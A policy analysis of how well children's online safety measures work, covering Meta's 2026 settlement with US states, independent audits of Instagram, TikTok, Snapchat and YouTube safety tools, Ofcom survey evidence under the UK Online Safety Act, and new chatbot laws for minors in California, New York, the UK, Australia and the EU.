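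A court settlement between Meta and US states, entered on 26 August 2026, applies several of these approaches to Instagram and Facebook. Under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery will be off for teenagers, and nobody, including a parent, can turn them back on.

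PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes two other requirements that seem well designed. When a parent relaxes the time limit, Meta must ask whether the change should last for the day, a week, 30 days or until further notice, so a tired parent can relax it temporarily. Meta must also regularly ask teenagers whether they want a chronological feed, without preselecting either answer, so they have to choose rather than keep a default. Meta has six months to make most of the changes, so there are no results yet.

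### The tests of Teen Accounts

The most detailed evidence on whether such settings work comes from *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director turned whistleblower, ran the first tests in March 2025 and repeated them in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research group.

The testers created fake Instagram accounts for teenagers, supervising parents and strangers, and left the teenagers' settings at their defaults. They then acted out realistic situations, such as an adult trying to message a child or a teenager misspelling a search for self-harm material. They tested 47 of the 53 safety tools and updates listed on Meta's website.

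A tool scored red if it was no longer available or a tester could get round it in under three minutes. It scored yellow if it worked but had a serious limitation, such as the user having to find it and switch it on. It scored green if it worked as described and Instagram switched it on or offered it without the user having to look for it.

| Type of tool | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
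| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and account type | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Tools received red scores for different reasons. Some were missing. Instagram had promised to prompt teenagers to use a feature called Take a Break, but no prompt appeared in either round and the settings menu no longer offered the feature. Hidden Words, a filter for abusive messages, was on by default but didn't work as described. It let one teen account send another a misogynistic insult that told the recipient to kill herself. Meta had also replaced the option for users to hide the number of views on their posts with an option to hide shares, without announcing the change.

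A regulator could find out that a tool is missing by looking for it, but would have to try to get past a filter to find out that it doesn't work. It would have to keep testing to catch later changes. A teenager changing a default that works, such as a 16-year-old making a private account public, is different from these failures. Fairplay found that Instagram didn't warn users about the risks when they did this.

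The most worrying result was that in March 2025 an adult could start a conversation with a teenager who didn't follow them, four years after Meta had announced that this would no longer be possible. Meta had fixed the fault by the second round. But Instagram still recommended adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and once a teenager followed one, that adult could message them. So even when the default worked as described, adult strangers could still reach teenagers through Instagram's recommendations.

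tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says* reports that Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading. The headline figure of 64% red does need careful reading. It gives a minor update the same weight as the block on adult messages, and the scoring was strict, since a tool that reduced harm without preventing it could score no better than yellow. Fairplay also campaigns for a US law that the findings support, although Cybersecurity for Democracy takes no position on legislation. The testers did not measure how often real teenagers run into these failures, and Fairplay acknowledges this. Meta is better placed to do so, but Fairplay complains that it publishes the number of its safety tools and not how well they protect teenagers.

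User complaints are a poor substitute for such figures. In a second report on Teen Accounts, which Time covered a few weeks later, 56% of teenage users said they hadn't reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now". A fall in complaints could therefore mean that teenagers had given up reporting problems.

### Four platforms in 2026

In June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University published a wider audit, which the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* summarises. They checked whether each advertised safety feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Of 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, 35 passed.

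On Instagram, 20 of 29 child safety features failed testing, as did 8 of 11 on Snapchat and about half of those on YouTube and TikTok, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Of the 51 failed features, 34 were broken, nine were missing and eight were too hard to find or set up. On Snapchat, adult accounts could find and message teen accounts freely. When a teen account searched for eating-disorder material, TikTok suggested further searches drawn from pro-anorexia communities.

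Instagram passed on 9 of 29 features in this audit and 8 of 47 in the earlier one. The higher pass rate isn't evidence of improvement, because the researchers used a different list of features and scored them differently.

Two protections that worked were simple settings that a company can check easily. Instagram made new teen accounts private, and TikTok's version for under-13s lets children watch videos but not comment or send messages. Laura Edelson, who led the research, concluded that making the safest experience the default works very well, as does removing a risky feature for the youngest users. The tools that had to recognise abuse between users all failed, and many of the filters relied on lists of banned words that a spelling mistake could defeat. An AI assistant's safeguards have to recognise dangerous conversations, so they are more like the filters than a private account.

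The audit shows that these accounts start out private, but neither it nor the companies' replies show how many are still private six months later. TikTok said its own review had confirmed that its features work as intended. YouTube said 84% of parents who had used its supervision tools felt more confident about their child's safety, but that figure doesn't measure what children see.

### After the Children's Code

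The audits also help us judge what the UK's Children's Code achieved. In 2021, the year the Code took effect, Meta announced several protections for young Instagram users, including the block on messages from adults, Hidden Words, a control on sensitive recommendations, an option to hide like and view counts, and a tool to block new accounts created by someone the user had already blocked. Given the timing, the Code may have pushed Meta to act, but the US Senate was also questioning Instagram's head about child safety that year.

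Counting announcements is a poor way to measure the Code's effect. Meta's list of 53 consists of press releases, some of which describe updates to older tools or features that no longer exist. The testers tried the five protections from 2021 four years later and found a fault in every one, although Meta fixed the block on adult messages between the two rounds of testing. Fairplay wrote most about the tools that failed, so these five may be worse than the typical protection Meta announced. Even so, someone who counted five new protections in 2021 would have greatly overestimated how well Instagram protected teenagers in 2025.

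The Code may have had more effect on privacy, since private accounts are among the few Instagram protections that passed the 2026 audit. The audit result doesn't show whether Meta would have introduced them without the Code, but a regulator can at least check in a few minutes whether a service meets a requirement for high-privacy defaults.

### Reminders and time limits

Only one in three of the tools against compulsive use passed the 2026 audit. Teen Accounts remind users to leave Instagram after 60 minutes, but in the 2025 tests a teenager could snooze the reminder for the rest of the day. Only a supervising parent could set a firm limit. To limit notifications to messages from friends, a teenager had to work through 50 switches on ten screens.

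None of this shows how much time the reminders save. Fairplay wants regulators to ask Meta how many teenagers close the app when they see one, and for how long. The settlement should produce some answers. By late December 2026, Meta must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and notify them after any 15 minutes of continuous use. It must then give an independent auditor separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and those who average at least 90. Separate figures matter because an overall average could fall even if only light users left earlier and heavy users ignored every prompt. The figures would also help the UK government, which plans to require breaks for under-18s on AI chatbots.

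The two-hour limit is firmer than a reminder, but it doesn't count messaging or videos of 22 minutes or more. A teenager could use up the limit on short clips and then watch a long video, or open TikTok. The settlement partly addresses this. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar rules, Meta's limit will fall to an hour on each app and the night-time block will run from 10pm to 7am.

Spending less time on Instagram may not reduce harm. Béjar objects that the settlement lets Meta define harm, and compares the limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). The comparison is too harsh if much of what teenagers see is harmless, but he is right that a time limit does not change what Instagram recommends in the first hour.

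### The UK's plan for 16- and 17-year-olds

The UK's planned defaults for older teenagers are weaker than Meta's in one important way, because the teenagers can switch them off. The UK government proposed in July 2026 to mute notifications overnight and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds, in addition to the midnight-to-6am block. Livestreaming and contact from strangers would also be off by default, including in games, according to the government's *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online*.

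Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister a few days later, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted that it was unclear whether the new government would keep the plan. In December, Downing Street said restrictions due in May 2027 would protect children from addictive features (Harding, 2026, *Britain takes aim at teenage ‘doomscrolling’ with sweeping social media ban*).

Nobody has tested these defaults on real platforms. The government's four-week pilot included an overnight curfew, but this was a household rule, not a setting that a 17-year-old could turn off alone. Companies would also have a commercial reason to encourage teenagers to turn the features back on. In the 2025 tests, Instagram prompted a new teen account to switch on disappearing messages, which users can't report once they vanish, and displayed a shower of emojis when the tester agreed.

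A good trial would randomly assign areas to three groups: one where 16- and 17-year-olds have the defaults switched on but can turn them off, one where only a parent can turn them off, and one where the settings are left alone. Assigning areas is better than assigning individuals because a teenager has less reason to stay up if their friends are offline too. The trial should last most of a school year, to show how many teenagers still have the settings on after the first few weeks.

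The share who keep the defaults would be a misleading measure of success. Imagine 1,000 17-year-olds, 300 of whom use social media after midnight. If 200 of those 300 turn the curfew off and everyone else leaves it on, 80% have kept the default, but it has stopped only a third of the night-time users. Researchers should therefore compare everyone in the areas with the defaults, including those who switched them off, with everyone in the areas without them:

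effect = average night-time use without the defaults − average night-time use with the defaults

To test night-time defaults, researchers should measure phone use at night across all apps, in case teenagers move to games or chatbots, and record sleep. To test the other defaults, they would need to ask teenagers regularly about harmful content and contact from strangers.

If the government instead switches on the defaults everywhere at once, researchers could still compare people just under 18 with people who have just turned 18 and lost the default protections. That evidence would be weaker, because people can also legally buy alcohol and go to nightclubs once they turn 18, which changes how late they stay up regardless of their Instagram settings.

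## Have duties of care made social media safer for children?

A duty of care is meant to cover all serious risks, whereas a protective default deals with one at a time. The UK is the best place to test whether it does, because Ofcom surveyed children before and after the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties took effect on 25 July 2025.

### How the UK duty works

A company first carries out a children's access assessment to decide whether children are likely to use its service. Ofcom expects that children are likely to use most services without highly effective age assurance. The company must then assess the risks to those children and take measures to protect them, according to Bates Wells' *Online Safety Act update*.

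Ofcom recommends measures in a code of practice. The law treats a company that follows the code as complying, but a company may choose different measures. Ofcom can investigate a suspected breach and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in the UK or cut off its income.

The Act puts the most harmful material in two main categories. Primary priority content is pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies must prevent children of all ages from encountering it. Priority content includes bullying, abuse and hatred, violent content, dangerous stunts and harmful substances. For this content, companies have a weaker duty to protect children in the age groups they judge to be at risk.

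Suppose a video app allows posts that promote extreme dieting. Because the app has no age check, its provider should conclude in its access assessment that children are likely to use it. In its risk assessment, the provider should then identify a high risk of eating-disorder content, especially if the app recommends similar videos to anyone who watches one. Under the code, the provider would use highly effective age assurance to find out which users are children and keep this material away from them.

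The weak point is that companies assess their own risks. Several of the code's measures apply only where the risk is medium or high, so a company that underrates the risk from its feed can do too little and still appear to follow the code. Ofcom reviewed companies' early efforts in December 2025. Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that a substantial number of the risk assessments were inconsistent or incomplete, and that companies often gave little attention to risks from design, such as algorithms that make harmful posts more visible.

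### What children told Ofcom

Ofcom's main evidence comes from its Children's Online Safety Tracker, a survey that recruits children through parents on online panels. According to *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, researchers interviewed 3,387 children aged 8 to 17 between 18 November and 21 December 2025. They asked 1,652 of them, all aged 11 to 17 and at secondary school, about harmful content. Ofcom compares their answers with those from a separate sample in spring 2025, whereas Australia's evaluation follows the same children over time.

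Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, gives the results.

| Children aged 11 to 17 | Before the duties | About four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled at least one listed kind of harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% |
| Recalled primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Recalled bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset or scared them, or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |
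| Always or mostly happy that what they saw online suited their age | 81% | 74% |

With samples of this size, a figure near 70% has to move by about 3.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. The rise from 70% to 73% is smaller than that, so exposure may not have risen at all. Using the same margin, the true change was probably somewhere between a fall of half a point and a rise of 6.5 points:

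3 ± 3.5 = −0.5 to +6.5

The survey is fairly good evidence that the share of children who encountered harmful content didn't fall much. It is less useful for rare material. About 6% of the children asked had seen suicide content, and a fall to 5% would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why fewer children reported being upset

The fall from 29% to 24% is statistically significant. It is compatible with the flat result because Ofcom asked two different questions. For one, children had to think of something inappropriate that had upset them, scared them or made them uncomfortable. For the other, they picked what they had seen or heard from a list of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content. A 15-year-old who scrolls past a cruel comment about a classmate may not think of it when asked about upsetting content, but may recognise it as bullying on the list.

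Ofcom suggests that the most extreme content may have become less common, but warns that children may misremember what they saw and how they felt. Two other results cast doubt on the suggestion. The share of children who recalled seeing primary priority content didn't fall, although that category includes material of varying severity. Fewer children were also happy that what they saw suited their age. Some children may have got used to harmful content, as many teenage Instagram users said they had.

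The headline figure also can't show whether each child saw less harmful content, because one violent video counts the same as fifty. Suppose harmful posts reach a child at random, at an average of λ posts every four weeks. The chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − e^(−λ)

If a company halves the number of harmful posts, a child who used to see ten on average will see five, but the chance of seeing at least one barely changes, from almost 100% to 99.3%. For a child who used to see one on average, that chance falls from 63% to 39%. Ofcom's flat result is therefore much stronger evidence against a big improvement for lightly exposed children than for heavily exposed ones. But children who had seen harmful content recalled nearly five different kinds of it on average in both waves, so there is little sign of progress for the heavily exposed either.

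Children may also not want to admit in a survey arranged through their parents that they have seen pornography, and Ofcom didn't ask the youngest secondary pupils about suicide or self-harm content. Ofcom argues that any misunderstanding of the questions should be the same in both waves, which would leave the trend reliable. This assumption may not hold if publicity about the new law changed what children regard as harmful.

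### Feeds, comments and games

Results for individual services suggest that some improved while others got worse. Among children who had seen primary priority content, the share who saw it on YouTube fell from 32% to 25% and on Facebook from 30% to 23%, while the share who saw it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%. These shares also depend on which services children use, so children moving from Facebook to TikTok can change both figures even if neither service changes.

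Personal feeds remained the most common route to harmful content. Among children who had seen such content and answered follow-up questions about one example, 37% had seen it on their feed before the duties and 35% afterwards. The share who saw it in comments rose from 14% to 21%. Only 1% in the second wave had searched for it, so deliberate searching doesn't explain most exposure.

Younger children probably need different protections. In a pilot with 190 pupils aged 8 to 11, nearly two-thirds recalled encountering priority content. Of these, 60% had seen some on Roblox, a gaming platform. When asked about a specific example, only 10% of them had come across it while scrolling a feed, and none had while using AI. The pilot wasn't representative, and more than half of the pupils were 8 or 9, so it is weak evidence about AI use among teenagers.

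### What other surveys add

Families seem to have noticed the new rules. Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, according to Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act*. Internet Matters found that 54% of the children thought the content they had seen recently was more child-friendly, but 49% had experienced harm online in the past month. A child may see better content overall and still encounter something harmful. Asking children whether things have improved is also weaker evidence than measuring their exposure before and after the rules, because they have to remember what their feeds used to be like.

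The same survey found that 32% of the children had bypassed an age check, whereas in Ofcom's research only 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had done so in the past year. The figures may differ partly because Internet Matters counted children who had entered a fake date of birth, which doesn't show that they could get past a face scan.

A later Internet Matters survey, from April and May 2026, covered 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026) reports that 52% had experienced at least one harm covered by the Act in the past 12 months. Ofcom's figure for just four weeks was 73%. Other things being equal, a longer period should produce a higher figure, so much of the difference must come from the children's ages and how the researchers asked. Neither figure reliably shows how many children are exposed. Both are more useful for tracking changes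 over time, as long as the questions stay the same.

Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, reached a similar conclusion over a longer period. The law requires such a report at least every three years. Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence of a change in how severely the content affected them. Ofcom recommended adding body stigma and depression content to the priority category. In the earlier tracker, 45% of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen at least one of these types of content.

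The October finding was that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed, although William (2026), in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, describes it as a lack of change in the number of children "suffering harm". Harm could still have fallen, for example if children saw fewer suicide posts or got help sooner. The share who told an adult about harmful content rose from 10% to 15% between the two waves of the tracker, and from 9% to 21% among 11- and 12-year-olds. That may have helped some of them, but nobody has shown that it reduced harm.

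### What enforcement has changed

By August 2026, Ofcom had fined ten providers a total of just over £6 million following its investigations (Ofcom, *UK children protected from more high-risk sites*, 2026). That averages about £600,000 per provider, which could hurt a small website.

The clearest changes in conduct have come from small, dangerous sites. After Ofcom contacted their providers, without formal investigations, two sites that host graphic violence introduced age checks, and seven others, including two dedicated to suicide content, blocked UK visitors. Blocking a suicide site could save a child's life, even though too few children visit such sites to affect the tracker's headline figure. But teenagers may still reach a blocked site through a VPN, and Ofcom has not published evidence of how many do.

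Many pornography sites added age checks too, though some of their visitors moved to sites without checks. The checks also have to work, and in September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography.

Change on the big social media platforms has been slower. In March 2026 Ofcom demanded stronger protections from Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. DIGIT reports that some of the platforms made new commitments, but TikTok and YouTube didn't commit to any significant changes to their feeds, which they said were already safe for children. Ofcom disagreed, and in July it opened an investigation into TikTok. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) announced the investigation and expressed doubts about age inference. Ofcom's *Platforms must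 take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) lists measures against grooming that Snapchat began to introduce in November. Ofcom's pressure may have contributed to these measures, but they are too recent to have affected any of the survey results.

Ofcom's powers are weakest against companies with no assets in the UK. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director explains that fines are hard to collect from such companies (Griffiths, 2026). If a company refuses to pay but has blocked UK users or added age checks, Ofcom can't get a court order against it for the unpaid fine alone. Such an order would not immediately protect more children, but it would make future fines a better deterrent.

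### Is the law failing, or the regulator?

In November the Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned four people who had helped to shape the Act (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). All four had a reason to defend the law, and Jeremy Wright, a former minister who had championed it, admitted that he was not the most impartial observer.

Wright thought the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was willing to do. Lorna Woods, who developed the duty of care with Will Perrin, pointed out that Ofcom had concentrated on two things the Act specifically mentions, taking down illegal content and checking ages. If they are right, the results so far are better evidence about a narrow version of the duty than about the wider one that Woods and Perrin proposed. This fits the evidence that the largest companies have resisted changes to the design of their feeds. But if the duty works only with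 an unusually bold regulator, that is a weakness other countries should consider before copying it.

Wright also argued that online harms are multiplying, so a lack of improvement may not mean failure. LSE's *The EU Kids Online 2026 comparative study* gives this some support. It reports that the share of children elsewhere in Europe who had been upset online in the past month rose from 7% in 2020 to 23% in 2025. If British children would otherwise have seen a similar rise, a flat result could hide a real benefit. But this is weak evidence, because the European figures span five years, including a pandemic, and don't show what happened during the few months that Ofcom studied.

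### The European Union and the United States

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. The European Commission supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The Commission has used the law against addictive design more directly than Ofcom has. In 2024, after the Commission challenged a TikTok scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, TikTok withdrew it in the EU and made a binding promise not to bring it back. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the law, partly because the company had not properly assessed their effect on minors. TikTok rejected this. A preliminary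 finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer, so it doesn't prove a breach. Any change to TikTok's design would still have to be tested for its effect on what children see.

The United States has no general federal duty of care for social media, so families and states have gone to court, usually under consumer-protection or negligence law. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child safety on its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts. The larger consequence was Meta's $17 billion settlement with US states in August, which includes the time limits and night-time block for teenagers.

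Court cases can impose far larger costs on companies than Ofcom has so far, and trials can reveal what those companies knew about their products. But lawsuits usually begin after someone has been harmed, and they take years to finish. A verdict in one young woman's case also can't show how much social media harms children in general, let alone whether the case made anyone safer. The settlement may eventually provide evidence on safety.

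### Is it too early to judge?

Woods told the committee that the Act was difficult to assess because the codes had taken time to arrive and enforcement was only beginning. Whether this is a good defence depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Could it have changed by late 2025? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks that children notice | Yes, companies control them | The share of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles who met a check beyond declaring their age rose from 10% to 22% by January 2026 |
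| Replies to children's reports of harmful content | Yes | The share told that the service would look into it rose from 13% to 27%, among fewer than 120 children in each wave |
| Harmful content in feeds | Yes, for users the company knows are children | Little sign of change |
| Bullying by other users | Partly, since companies can moderate it but can't stop every cruel comment | Recalled exposure rose from 58% to 62% |
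| Better conduct because of large fines | Not on the biggest platforms, which Ofcom had not fined heavily | Too early to tell |
| Long-term mental health | No | The tracker was not designed to measure it |

The defence is weakest for feeds. Companies decide what their algorithms recommend, change them often and had months to prepare, because Ofcom published the code in April 2025. They didn't need to wait for a fine or a change in children's habits before removing self-harm and eating-disorder posts from the feeds of users they already knew were 14. Yet if we combine the overall exposure figures with the share who met their example on a feed, about 26% of all 11- to 17-year-olds had this experience in both waves:

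Before: 70% × 37% ≈ 26%

After: 73% × 35% ≈ 26%

This estimate is rough because the follow-up questions covered only one example per child, but it shows no sign of the large early fall in harmful recommendations that the code was supposed to produce.

It is too early to rule out a benefit from stronger enforcement. If Ofcom's investigation forces TikTok to change how it treats young users, researchers could compare it with services that didn't change, which would give much better evidence than another national average. They should ask how often children see harmful posts as well as whether they see any, and check a sample of children's feeds with the families' consent.

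## What the law now requires of AI assistants used by minors

Twelve US states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, a year after the UK's duties of care for children took effect, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Like the older rules for social media, these laws rely on age assurance, protective defaults and duties to reduce risk. Several also forbid a chatbot from telling a child certain things, such as that it is in love with them.

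| Law | Chatbots covered | Age check | What changes for minors | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | None; extra duties apply to known minors | AI notice, break reminders, limits on sexual content | Harmed users can sue | January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | The same | Check every user or protect everyone | Time and memory limits, banned behaviours, crisis protocol | Public prosecutors; harmed children and parents | January 2027 (age), July 2027 (most duties) |
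| New York, S9051-B | Almost any general chatbot | Reasonable check before offering an "unsafe" feature | Twelve banned features | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Some, depending on their functions | Highly effective, for the most harmful material | Less harmful content; romantic-chatbot ban and breaks planned | Ofcom | July 2025; new rules to follow |
| Australia, industry codes | Those that can produce restricted material | Required where the risk is high | No sexual or self-harm material | eSafety | March 2026 |
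| EU, AI Act | AI systems generally | None specific to chatbots | No harmful exploitation of a child's age; AI notice | National authorities | February 2025 and August 2026 |

### California's first law

SB 243 applies to companies that make companion chatbots available in California. For all users, these companies must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. For users they know are minors, they must also give notice that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

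The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires annual reports to the state starting in July 2027. Harmed users can seek at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

The main weakness of SB 243 is that its extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

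### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025. The law closes the gap in SB 243 by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to everyone (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

An operator that admits under-18s must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. This is a duty of care in all but name. The law adds four default settings that only a parent can change:

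- The chatbot does not use past conversations in new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts an hour at most.
- Total chatting time is two hours a day.

The defaults stay on if no parent has linked an account. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may reopen a saved conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. Companies must let parents switch off access completely for a child under 16, but not for an older one.

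Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or helping a child hide their chatbot use from parents. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, one bad reply does not automatically break the law.

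A separate clause allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. This partly addresses critics' fears of over-blocking, but the clause doesn't mention sexual health or gender identity.

If the operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. It can't alert the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

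Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, twice the maximum in California's design code, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and parents can sue only after actual harm, and only over specific protections such as the crisis protocol and the defaults. Only prosecutors can enforce the general duty to reduce risks.

Independent auditors must check compliance every two years, starting by January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption addresses in part an objection, recorded in a California State Assembly analysis, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. But it also covers small companies' companion apps, which can be very risky.

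SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three protections for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California law appears to give minors less protection on chatbots than it did in 2026, although the suicide protocol still applies to all users.

### What an assistant would do under each option

Suppose the law covers a general-purpose assistant that a company offers through an app and a website. If the company chooses to determine users' ages, it starts with a signal from the user's device. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that another California law requires operating systems to collect an age when someone sets up an account. The app must request that information and receives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

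The website often won't get a signal, so the company has to reasonably determine for itself that a user isn't a minor. The state's proposed regulations allow facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not a typed date of birth. The final rules, due by the end of 2026, may determine whether the kind of age prediction OpenAI uses would be enough.

A 15-year-old gets a restricted version of the assistant that adults can use after passing an age check. If she wants to revise chemistry for 90 minutes, her session ends after an hour. The next day, the assistant can't use what she got wrong to help her unless a parent has turned memory on.

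The signal is accurate only if the age on the device matches the user's. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, so a 12-year-old on a parent's phone could get the adult assistant even though the company had followed the required steps. Most companies could therefore comply and still fail to recognize many minors.

If the company instead protects everyone, it doesn't need to ask most users anything. But a nurse or programmer would also face the two-hour limit, and the company couldn't lift it without actual knowledge that the user was an adult. Adults who wanted the full product would therefore still have to prove their age. In April, CalChamber complained in its *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that an earlier version seemed to impose duties towards adults. The final law explicitly imposes such duties, but only on companies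 that choose to protect everyone.

Applying the protections to all users may suit a homework app used mostly by children. Providers of large assistants will probably choose age checks, because too many of their adult users work with the assistant for hours or rely on its memory.

A company can also bar minors. It would still have to determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but would avoid most of the other duties. Character.AI, a large companion service, had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. If general-purpose assistants did the same, minors would lose help with schoolwork as well as the riskier conversations.

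### New York's twelve banned features

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. California's SB 243 follows it fairly closely, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. A newer New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, except those for customer service or internal business use and narrow tools that can't discuss other subjects.

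An operator may not offer any of twelve "unsafe" features to a user unless it has checked that the user isn't a minor. Users can declare that they are under 18, but can't simply declare that they are adults. The operator must offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

Some of the banned features are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret, but other bans could cover ordinary teaching. An assistant must not suggest that it is a fictional character who is human, which might rule out playing Macbeth for an English class. It must not imply a professional relationship with the user, so saying "as your tutor" could break the rule. It also must not use personal information from a previous session, which could include the fact that a pupil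 has dyslexia.

The attorney general can make regulations to clarify these rules, and a court might read them narrowly. But penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a cautious company won't want to be the test case. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's Business Council warned in May that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). That would happen only if companies found it too difficult or expensive to build a compliant version for teens.

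Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* also argues that the bill's age rules are contradictory, because they define a minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18 yet require operators to check everyone's age. But the check is a separate condition, so a company can't offer the banned features just because it doesn't know who is a child.

Lawmakers weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. The version the New York State Senate received in January would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption that a chatbot that encouraged self-harm had contributed to the injury. Lawmakers removed both provisions, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. The January bill banned flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, but the final law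 bans it altogether.

### The UK, Australia and the European Union

The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or databases, or provides pornography. It may not cover a chatbot that only answers from its training. A provider could therefore have duties under the Act when its assistant looks up fasting advice on the web but not when the assistant writes the advice itself, though a child may not notice the difference.

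In February 2026 the UK government said it would extend the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbots. The extension would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in the UK. It would not by itself cover a dangerous but legal diet plan, so it would be narrower than the child-safety duties that apply to social media.

The government also plans to bar under-18s from chatbots designed for romantic relationships, though not from general-purpose assistants, and to require breaks for under-18s on all AI chatbots. How well the breaks work will depend heavily on how often they come and whether a child can dismiss them. A reminder that a child can dismiss with one tap is much weaker than California's one-hour limit.

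Australia's industry codes cover chatbots, although its social media age limit doesn't apply to assistants. Since March 2026, services that could produce sexual material, or material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, have had to keep it from children and use age assurance where the risk is high. eSafety can seek penalties as large as those under the social media age limit. The codes depend mainly on what a service can produce, so a companion app that avoids this material may comply even if a child becomes dependent on it.

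The EU has no equivalent of Adam's Law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and since August 2026 it has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI. The ban could cover a companion that manipulates a lonely 13-year-old, but a regulator would have to show exploitation and likely harm. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, and a standalone assistant fits poorly into either category.

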